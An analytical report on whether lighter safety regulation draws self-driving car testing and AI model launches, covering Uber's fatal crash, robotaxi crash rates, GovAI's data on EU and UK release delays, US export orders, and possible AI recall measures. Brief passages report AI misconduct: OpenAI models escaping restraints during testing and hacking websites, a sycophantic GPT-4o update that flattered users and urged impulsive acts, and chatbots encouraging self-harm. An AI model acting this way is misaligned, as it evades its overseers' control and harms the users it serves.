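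The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it could no longer avoid hitting her. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, and relied on the operator to take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on.

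The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

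The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk after taking drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient supervision of testing. Ducey had set up an oversight committee in 2015, but it met only twice. One member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without adding much safety, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies.

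Uber stopped its tests in every city immediately after the crash. Ducey suspended the company's testing in Arizona eight days later (Korosec, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*). But Arizona did not change its rules, and in late 2019 the NTSB noted that other companies could still test there just as Uber had.

Uber resumed testing in Pennsylvania in December 2018, with two operators in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. The state had introduced a voluntary permit by then, and Uber and the five other developers testing there all applied for one. They all had to answer follow-up questions before they got it. Officials told the NTSB that companies value the permit as a stamp of approval. So developers don't always avoid review, and a company with a damaged reputation may have good reason to seek it.

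### What one death can show

The death is some evidence that Uber's testing was dangerous. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. Uber had about 40 self-driving cars in Tempe. Even if each had covered 100,000 miles a year since the move from San Francisco, they would have driven only about 5 million miles in total. At the national rate, the chance of a death in that distance is about 6%.

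The location of the first death is much weaker evidence that Arizona's rules were to blame for it. If two states were equally risky and had the same amount of testing, the first death would happen in the state with lighter rules half the time.

It's also unclear whether California's review would have prevented the crash. California required operators to be trained and to monitor the car, but the NTSB's account of its rules mentions no requirement for a second operator. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and the operator ignored the ban. A reviewer might have asked how Uber enforced it, and the NTSB wanted Arizona to start doing roughly that. Pennsylvania had no guidance when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash, so the same failure could have happened there.

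Self-driving cars have also crashed in California despite its strict rules, but the permit system let officials respond quickly. In 2023 the state told Cruise, GM's self-driving company, to halve its fleet after one of its cars hit a fire truck.

### Trucks and robotaxis in Texas

Driverless trucks are a clearer example of a whole industry choosing a state with lighter regulation. Texas created a legal way for them to operate in 2017. Six years later, California had still not set rules for initial trials. By then, Kodiak, Aurora and Gatik, three companies with roots in California, had gone to Texas to test, according to Jalopnik's *Autonomous Truck Companies Are Leaving California For Texas*. *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, October 2026) reported that some of the trucks on Texas roads had no backup driver.

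Safety review accounts for only part of this. The Teamsters union led the campaign against driverless trucks in California to protect jobs as well as safety. Texas also has long, flat, fairly empty highways and usually clear weather, which suit trucks that rely on cameras and other sensors.

Nuro, a Californian company that makes delivery robots, gave a similar mix of reasons for launching in Houston. Its head of state policy told Governing that Texas explicitly authorises self-driving vehicles and offers a path to commercial service (*Regulatory Landscapes Determine Paths for AV Futures*). She also mentioned the flat terrain, the 6,200 miles of road and the variety of customers. More recently, Nuro has planned to launch first in California, the stricter state. It is supplying the technology for a robotaxi service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026)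 reports that, as of June 2026, the service was due to start in the San Francisco Bay Area that year and reach Houston by mid-2027.

Tesla fits the arbitrage pattern better. It launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, at first for invited riders (CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*), and began removing the safety monitors from its cars in January 2026. It still can't offer paid driverless rides in California, although its competitors Waymo and Zoox can. In December, Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* noted that the vast majority of Tesla's robotaxis were in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions.

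If California had the same rules as Texas, Tesla would probably have started driverless rides there too, because California's market is so large. Safety rules therefore probably affected the order of Tesla's launches. But Tesla is also converting a factory in Texas to build more Cybercabs, its two-seat robotaxis, so it might have started in Austin anyway. Tesla does apply for permits in some places. In August 2026, Nevada authorised it to run up to 5,000 driverless cars around Las Vegas in the first year, and Waymo up to 1,000, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

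### Did anyone leave when Texas tightened its rules?

Texas has since made its rules stricter. A law passed in 2025 requires companies that run self-driving vehicles commercially to get state authorisation, and the requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Each vehicle must have a recording device, comply with traffic law and be able to reach a safe state if its system fails, among other conditions listed in FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). Companies certify that their own vehicles comply, according to Dallas Express, and the state doesn't test this before granting authorisation. The DMV can investigate serious incidents and has opened a public complaints process, described in its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*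 (2026).

On the day enforcement began, Waymo had registered 577 vehicles and Tesla 42, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Avride, a smaller competitor, had 317, according to the Serbian report *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026). By 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 and Waymo 1,321, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

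The two largest operators clearly didn't leave. How much they grew is less certain, because a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Kothari cites a crowd-sourced tracker that put Tesla's fleet across all states at just over 1,300 cars in early December, fewer than Tesla had registered in Texas alone two weeks earlier.

Smaller companies may have left Texas unnoticed. The official count began only when the rules took effect, so it doesn't record who was operating there before then. Companies had also known about the law for a year and could have left before it took effect.

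The bigger problem is that Texas tightened its rules only slightly. Companies there can certify their own vehicles, so they have hardly any reason to move, and the rules are still much lighter than California's. The growth in registrations shows that a modest requirement didn't drive the large operators away, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to a permit system like California's. Still, Texas added rules after the industry had arrived, which is the opposite of what we would expect if states were competing to loosen them.

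Enforcement began after incidents involving Waymo cars. In March one tried to go the wrong way on a carpool lane in Houston, and in April another drove into floodwater, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). After the flood incident, Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles, roughly six times as many as it had registered in Texas in May. Recalls come under federal law, so a company can't avoid them by moving to another state.

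### Waymo in California

Waymo is the main evidence that strict rules don't keep self-driving cars out. It obtained California's permits and now runs two of its largest services there. In the second quarter of 2026 it averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week nationally, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). The Bay Area and Los Angeles each had more than the 558,000 miles that Tesla's entire driverless network covered in its best week, so California must account for at least 28% of Waymo's driving, compared with about 10% for Austin, Texas, where review is lighter.

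Waymo's launch order gives more support to the arbitrage explanation. The company opened its first driverless service for the public in the Phoenix area, not in California, where it is based. In 2019 it was the only company with a California permit to test without anyone in the car, but it hadn't yet begun those tests. Arizona's lighter rules may have influenced the choice, but so may Phoenix's wide roads and dry weather.

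California's rules may therefore have delayed Waymo, but they did not keep it out. The state has tens of millions of people and many of the industry's engineers, which makes a permit worth the effort for a company that can get one. Waymo might have taken much longer to enter a smaller market with the same rules.

### Crashes by operator

Companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems to the federal road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whichever state they happen in. Raw counts mean little because the fleets differ so much in size. Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 reports since 2021 and Tesla has filed only 43 for its robotaxis, but Waymo has also driven far more miles. The table gives the mileage for each count.

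| Fleet | Period | Miles | Crashes counted | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, early service | June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | about 800,000 | 14 of any severity | 57,000 |
| Tesla, driverless | 22 January to September 2026 | almost 2 million | 24 of any severity | 83,000 |
| Waymo, driverless | 2020 to June 2026 | 271.3 million | about 185 with an injury | 1.5 million |

The early Tesla figures come from Fortune (2026) and cover cars with a safety monitor on board. The figures for driverless Teslas come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog that is critical of Tesla and uses the federal reports. The number of Waymo crashes is inferred from Waymo's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 1,026 crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo's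 cars.

The last column can't be used to compare the two companies, because the Tesla rows include minor bumps and the Waymo row counts only crashes with injuries. Motorhead describes one driverless Tesla crash that put someone in hospital, which is more comparable to the crashes in Waymo's row. One such crash in 2 million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles, and Waymo's injury crash rate of about 0.7 is well inside that range. By September, Tesla's driverless cars had not driven far enough for anyone to tell whether they injure people more often than Waymo's.

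Tesla's own statements are not a good guide to its safety record. In July it claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 driverless miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), although at least six federal crash reports had been filed by then. *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (DoNews, 2026), a machine-written brief on Tesla's first safety report, reports no injuries by 18 October, which is hard to reconcile with the hospital case.

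Motorhead's claim that the robotaxis have become less safe is doubtful too. At least six of the 24 driverless crashes happened in roughly the first 380,000 miles, and at most 18 in the next 1.6 million. The crash rate per mile therefore seems to have fallen, though the numbers are small.

Waymo's record is based on much more data, but its cars drive only on city roads that it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark comes from similar roads, so the result may not apply to highways or new cities.

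Waymo has both California's permits and a long safety record, but this doesn't show that the permits select for safety, because a company with a safer system and more experience should also find permits easier to get. The comparison of medical devices by launch order has the same problem.

### Comparing states

Nobody seems to have measured whether state rules affect crashes. In 2019 the NTSB said that no comprehensive study had tested state regulations against safety data, and it did not assume that California or Pennsylvania had the best approach. California's requirement to report disengagements, for example, might encourage a company to let its system keep driving when it should hand over control.

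If Waymo uses the same system everywhere, cars that satisfy California's rules are just as capable in Texas. Comparing Waymo's crash rates in California with those in Arizona and Texas would hold the operator constant, but it would then mostly measure differences in roads and traffic and leave out any benefit that California's rules bring to other states.

A better test would follow several companies before and after a state changes its rules, with other states as a control. Using the formula applied earlier to recalls of AI medical devices, researchers would need roughly 190 crashes to detect a crash rate 50% higher under one set of rules, if the mileage were split evenly between the two. At the rate in the table and 558,000 miles a week, Tesla alone would report that many in about seven months. Finding a state that changes its rules substantially would be harder. The Texas law required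 so little of companies that even a large study might find no effect.

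## Release records of general-purpose AI models

The developer of a general-purpose AI model can usually open it to another country by changing a setting, whereas a self-driving car company has to truck its fleet to another state. Launch dates for AI models should therefore reflect the developer's choices fairly closely. If lighter safety review attracts developers, they should tend to release models in the United States, which usually has the lighter rules, before releasing them in the EU.

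*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, is the main count of how often AI developers release models late or not at all in the EU and Britain. It covers 375 releases of large language models, the kind behind chatbots, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared launches in the EU and Britain with those in the United States, and looked for the most likely reason for each late or missing release.

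### How often models reach Europe late

The four developers delayed or withheld 11% of their releases in the EU and 7% in Britain.

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four developers | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in getting the top-ranked model | 71 days, web app only | none |

These effects are small compared with those for the riskiest medical devices, which reached Europe years before the United States when Europe's device rules were lighter. About nine in ten AI models reached the EU with no recorded delay.

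GovAI's total of 68 delays and non-releases seems to count the EU and Britain separately, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which together make roughly 68. A model withheld from both would then appear twice, and the number of different models affected could be little more than 40.

The percentages also give every release equal weight, so a minor variant that arrives a week late counts as much as a flagship model that never arrives. GovAI therefore checked how long each market had to wait for whichever model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Britain never had to wait, and the EU had to wait once in eight years, for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

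Meta's high rate raises the average. If Meta made a fifth of the releases, for example, the other three developers together would have delayed or withheld only about 7% of theirs in the EU. The overall figure may depend a good deal on one company's disputes with European regulators.

Delays have become rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four developers delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or Britain. If the old EU rate of 11% still applied, the chance of seeing no delays would depend on how many models they released. It would be 10% with 20 releases, the number expected at the whole period's average pace of about four a month, and below 1% with 40.

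GovAI suggests that the developers have changed from research organisations into businesses, with legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere. It also suggests that regulators have made it clearer how data protection law applies to language models.

### How far the causes can be trusted

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The other three are in neither group. GovAI calls the 56 attributions tentative and says regulation may not have been the only cause.

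The researchers worked from public sources, which vary in the strength of their evidence. A regulator's order is the best evidence. For instance, Italy's data protection authority opened a case against OpenAI in 2023 that led to a temporary restriction of ChatGPT there, so the reason Italians lost access is documented. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, a court in Rome overturned the fine in early 2026 on procedural grounds, because responsibility for OpenAI had passed to the Irish regulator.

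More often, outsiders have only the company's explanation or must infer a reason from the timing. Burke (2025), in *Innovation Gap*, asked Bill Echikson of the Digital Innovation Initiative why AI products were arriving late in Europe. Echikson mainly blamed uncertainty about fines, but thought the companies might also be "making a political point about overregulation". A company has little reason to announce that it lacks the servers for a European launch, so the count of nine for the other causes may be too low.

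Regulation would remain the main cause of most of the 68 cases unless at least 22 of the 56 attributions to it were wrong. That conclusion is fairly safe if the errors are random, but less so if they all come from companies exaggerating the effect of the rules, because every error would then overstate regulation's role.

### Data protection rather than safety review

GovAI found that data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where developers wanted to train models on personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release. Because data protection law is not a form of safety review, the 56 cases are evidence that rules can change where developers launch, but not that safety review does.

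The pattern of delays supports this reading independently of what the companies said. If the AI Act's safety duties had caused the delays, they should have been most common for the leading models the duties cover, affected the web app and the API (the connection through which other software uses a model) alike, and increased after the duties began in August 2025. But the EU waited for only one top-ranked model, and only for its web app, and delays became rarer. Models that handle images, audio or live video also seem to have faced greater barriers than text models.

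Britain has nearly the same data protection law as the EU but no AI Act. The gap between 11% and 7%, or about 15 releases, is still weak evidence of the AI Act's effect, because most of the period came before the Act's duties for models applied. GovAI attributes the gap to tougher enforcement of data protection law in the EU and slower guidance on how that law applies to AI. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms, could also account for some of the gap, since it covers Meta and Google and does not apply in Britain.

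Data protection regulators and courts have since settled some of the questions that held up launches. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2025) reports that the Irish regulator and a German high court both accepted Meta's plan to train its AI on the public posts of European users. If delays fell because of such decisions, the delays were probably about data protection. But the timing would also fit GovAI's other explanation, that the developers had become more commercial.

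The lack of evidence that the AI Act has led companies to hold back models is only weak evidence that it has had no effect. GovAI's data cover only ten months in which the model duties applied, and none in which the Commission could enforce them. A company may also hold back a model because several laws, including the AI Act, together make Europe look risky. If it publicly mentions only the most immediate one, its statement may not reveal the AI Act's role.

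Still, the finding has shifted blame for the delays to data protection law. Markeviciute notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the European Parliament is considering amendments that would make data rules easier for AI developers. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to consider delays when designing AI rules. If the EU loosens its data rules to speed up launches, it will be responding to companies' launch decisions much as the race-to-the-bottom theory predicts, but without weakening safety review.

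### Three late launches

In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would not offer its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment there was "unpredictable". Its main complaint was about data protection, since European regulators had just made it pause plans to train on Facebook and Instagram users' posts. ActuIA describes the decision more broadly, as a refusal to face competition law, data protection law and the AI Act together.

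Meta still planned to launch the models in Britain, where it saw less uncertainty. Britain had friendlier data protection regulators and no AI Act, so either difference could explain the plan. The dispute over training data is the more likely explanation because it was already under way, while the AI Act's duties for models were still a year away.

The Llama models also show that people may still be able to use a model withheld from their region. When Meta released the models in September 2024, the licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies with their main office there, but it let Europeans use products that others had built on the models. Burke reports that after OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in late 2024, but not in the EU or Britain, online guides told Europeans how to reach it through a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

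Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and made it available to European and American businesses through the API on the same day, but the web app did not reach Europe until May. Safety concerns are unlikely to explain the delay, since Anthropic was already selling the model to European businesses and the AI Act was not yet in force. Data protection or ordinary product work is a more likely cause, because a consumer app collects personal data from the public and needs local payment and support.

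A third case involves Apple, whose releases the GovAI study does not cover. In June 2026, Apple said it could not bring Siri AI, its new assistant, to iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple claimed that regulators had rejected every proposal it made under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open some features to rivals (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026). The Commission blamed Apple for the delay (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026).

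The dispute was still going on in October. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, saw the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission and thought a wait of about five months would be the best case. Both accounts may be true, since the law could make the launch costly for Apple, and Apple could also gain if European customers noticed what they were missing. Neither account involves a safety review of Siri AI.

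Apple's decision to single out iPhones and iPads is more informative than either side's statements. The Digital Markets Act covers the operating systems of those two devices, whereas the AI Act treats a model the same on a phone as on a laptop.

### After the EU could enforce the AI Act

The GovAI data end two months before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers over model providers began. In *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, Figueiredo (2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers that don't appear in the earlier data.

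The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Less than three weeks later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of a recall after OpenAI's models had escaped from their restraints during training and testing and hacked into commercial and government websites. Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously spoken of recalls in connection with specific incidents.

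This gave developers a better reason to be cautious in Europe than they had in the spring. By the end of September, OpenAI had postponed the release of its latest model over security concerns (Euronews, *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns*, 2026). But the incidents themselves were reason enough for OpenAI to do this, and the American authorities were watching too. Safety review is meant to make developers hold a model back when it might be dangerous, and doing so everywhere is not arbitrage because the launch order stays the same.

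To find out whether enforcement has affected the launch order, researchers would have to compare the dates on which each model's app and API opened in the EU and the United States, for every model released since August. The Commission would be an obvious source for the European dates, but Cornelißen reports that when asked in September, it declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

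A few months of releases can reveal a large effect but not a moderate one. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 175 releases before enforcement and 175 after it to reliably detect a doubling of the EU rate from 11% to 22%. At four releases a month, 175 releases would take more than three years. The record of early 2026, which shows no delays, is a more useful baseline. If enforcement led developers to delay one release in ten, there would be a 96% chance of at least one delay among 30 releases. Researchers would still have to determine the cause of each delay, which can be contested, as in the Siri AI dispute.

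### Limits set by the United States

In June 2026 Europeans lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the American export order, not an EU rule. The order applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order.

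Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Despite this voluntary review, the US government ordered the suspension in a letter that gave no details of the security concern. For a developer deciding where to launch, the risk of a sudden, unexplained order is different from that of a long but predictable review. Medical device makers in the surveys complained about unpredictability as well as strictness.

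An American developer can't avoid such an order by launching in Europe first, because the order restricts foreigners' access. A report in which Fable 5 found software vulnerabilities had prompted the order. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities, so the order didn't keep this ability from foreigners.

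The government lifted the restrictions in stages. It let a set of US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

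In response to the episode, Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Users everywhere got the stricter version. This resembles the Brussels effect, though the pressure came from the US government rather than the EU.

In June, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to depend less on American models.

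Developers also restrict some models themselves. GovAI lists three that went only to selected organisations in early 2026: GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind. They don't affect the clean record for those months, which covers only publicly released models. The more often developers restrict their most capable models in this way, the less useful a count of public launches is for determining who gets the best models first.

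ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September 2026, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). This wait was longer than the EU's wait for the Claude 3 Opus web app. By contrast, the American and British governments now see frontier models before the public does (TLT, 2026).

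For part of ENISA's wait, the US government was deciding who could use the model, and a programme for a few trusted partners would have left out most organisations anyway. The dates alone therefore do not show that Anthropic was avoiding European rules. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is.

### Chinese developers and registration at home

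Chinese developers face the opposite choice, because the stricter review is at home. China's registration rules cover only services open to the public in mainland China, so a developer can sell access to foreign customers while its application at home is pending. Doing so to avoid the wait would be a very mild form of arbitrage, similar to a medical device maker selling in Europe while running trials for the FDA. However, only part of the Chinese review concerns safety.

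The GovAI study can't show how common this is, since all four of its developers are American. A test would compare the date each Chinese model became available abroad with the date its service entered the Chinese register. The dates could mislead where a company registers a service once and later updates the model behind it. They are even less informative for an open-weight model, because once the developer posts the files, the model is in effect released in every country where people can download them.

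American companies can face the same barrier when they release products in China. Chen (2026) reports in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that Siri AI is late in China as well as in the EU. China's registration requirement is a plausible reason for the delay there, and it would be closer to safety review than anything in Apple's European dispute. But Apple also has commercial and political reasons to move carefully in China, so the delay alone doesn't show that the requirement caused it.

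### Models and companies outside the count

Four large American developers are a poor guide to smaller ones. A start-up may launch in the EU later than elsewhere, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected, or it may pay less attention to the rules and launch everywhere at once, hoping that regulators will concentrate on its larger rivals. The rate of delay among small developers could therefore be higher or lower than 11%.

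Developers might also treat smaller markets differently from the EU. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, takes seriously the argument that companies might leave Britain rather than meet requirements they don't already meet elsewhere. The 7% figure can't test this, because Britain has not imposed such requirements on AI models. The figure suggests only that developers will sometimes withhold products from a medium-sized market because of its data protection rules.

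Open-weight releases are hard to include in a count of delays. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama models barred European developers from using them, but people in Europe could still obtain copies. Researchers have to decide whether to record the licence terms or what people could actually use.

The largest gap in release records is models that developers use only internally, which have no launch date. Kwon and Casper examine how the law treats them in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). These models often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Some are "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and a company may let them read its private code, change experimental code or start training runs. Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's internal code.

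A company that expects a difficult review can postpone the public launch everywhere, rather than launch first in a country with lighter review, and keep using the model for its own research. In release data, the model would appear late in all markets or not at all. Even if the company launched on the same day in the EU and the United States, its staff might have been using the model for months.

The rules only partly cover internal use. Kwon and Casper read the AI Act as applying when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for systems built solely for scientific research. But the Code of Practice requires the detailed report on a model only when the company places the model on the market. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use and require quarterly summaries, but neither defines how "extensively" a company must use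 a model before the duties apply.

Location matters more for internal models than for public ones, because a developer can choose where its own staff run an unreleased model. The RAISE Act, for example, applies only in New York, so a company might avoid its internal-use duties by doing the work in another state. Kwon and Casper note that regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. Launch dates would not show whether companies were already moving this work to places with lighter rules.

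## What could serve as a recall rate for AI models

The device evidence links launch order to later recalls. For AI models, researchers have measured only launch order. Nobody has established how often released models prove unsafe, or whether models launched first in jurisdictions with lighter review prove unsafe more often.

When a device maker recalls a product, hospitals have to act on the notice and a regulator records it. An AI developer can change a model on its own servers, and users in every country get the new version at about the same time, often without knowing it. No agency keeps a register of recalled models. A heart pump that stops is faulty in any hospital, but harm from a model depends more on the user, since the same list of software flaws helps one person repair a program and another attack it.

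The table lists the records that could stand in for recalls.

| Record | Who reports | What it counts | Denominator needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals and rollbacks | The developer, voluntarily | Versions the developer removed because of a fault | All versions released, including minor updates |
| Restrictions after harm | The developer, regulators or the press | Features blocked or limited | Products offering the feature in each country |
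| Public incident databases | Journalists and volunteers | Harms and near misses that become public | Amount of use, by model and country |
| Reports required by law | The developer, to a public body | Incidents above a legal threshold | Models the law covers, and their use |

### Withdrawals and rollbacks

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. On 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which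 took about 24 hours.

This rollback is close to a device recall, because the developer found a defect and removed the product. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. If the withdrawn update was one of them, the rollback rate was 20%, but with only five updates the 95% interval is from under 1% to about 72%. The denominator is also debatable, since each major update combines many smaller changes.

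The FDA counts some corrections as recalls even when the product stays in use. By that standard, OpenAI's change to the standing instructions and many new safety filters would also count, so most large models would have had a recall. If only full withdrawals count, there are very few recalls. Developers also retire old models routinely, so researchers would need to know why each model was withdrawn, and often only the developer can tell them.

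Withdrawals ordered by a government are easier to find, but they don't always indicate an unusually dangerous product. TNW's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called the June 2026 suspension a recall. It was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline, but Anthropic said weaker models could find the same software flaws that had prompted the order.

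Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that could help separate such cases. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack takes and how easily someone could find it. The scores could serve the same purpose as the FDA's recall classes, although the companies would help grade their own products.

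### Restrictions on Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce thousands of images of real people in bikinis or lingerie. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California opened an investigation, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*.

X first limited the image features to paying subscribers. In January 2026 it stopped Grok from editing photos to put real people in revealing clothing, and DW quotes X as saying that this applied to all users. X blocked Grok from generating new images of this kind only in jurisdictions where they are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also distinguishes between editing and generation in this way, but PBS describes both blocks as limited by jurisdiction.

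A study of launch order needs differences between countries, and X's block on new images provides one. But X applied the block according to each country's law, so counting restrictions would show more "recalls" of the same product in countries with stricter laws. The EU has since added to these legal differences by banning AI systems that create intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban also covers systems not designed for this purpose if such images are a foreseeable result and the safeguards are inadequate.

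Researchers could instead compare complaints per Grok user before and after January, in countries with and without the block on new images. X would have to supply the list of countries and the number of users in each. The person who made an image may also live in a different country from the person it shows. This comparison could test whether the block reduced harm, but not whether launch order predicts harm.

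### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects press reports and public submissions about alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor based on news reports. How to count harm that one model does to many people is unsolved, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, encountered this problem when they looked for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because two of the 2025 entries described whole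 classes of conversations. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the denominator, the number of relevant conversations. They combined figures on chatbot use with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They estimated that Americans had 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million were harmful, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million were harmful. The number of harmful conversations rose, but the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

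The fall depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own grading of its models' answers in difficult conversations. The researchers applied those results to all chatbots, so the rate is little use for comparing developers. But the example shows that a rate can be calculated if companies publish enough data, and that a raw count and a rate can move in opposite directions.

Without a denominator, incident counts partly reflect how large and well known a company is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Google's owner, Alphabet. The databases also rely heavily on English-language news, so they probably record a larger share of the harm in the United States than in most of Europe. That would make models launched first in the United States look more dangerous. *Underwriting the Agent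 Economy* (2026) warns that journalists may report fewer incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make newer models look safer.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared incidents by where developers released their models, or in what order. Existing datasets often lack the information needed for this comparison. For example, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children but did not record the country or the developer.

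### Reports required by law

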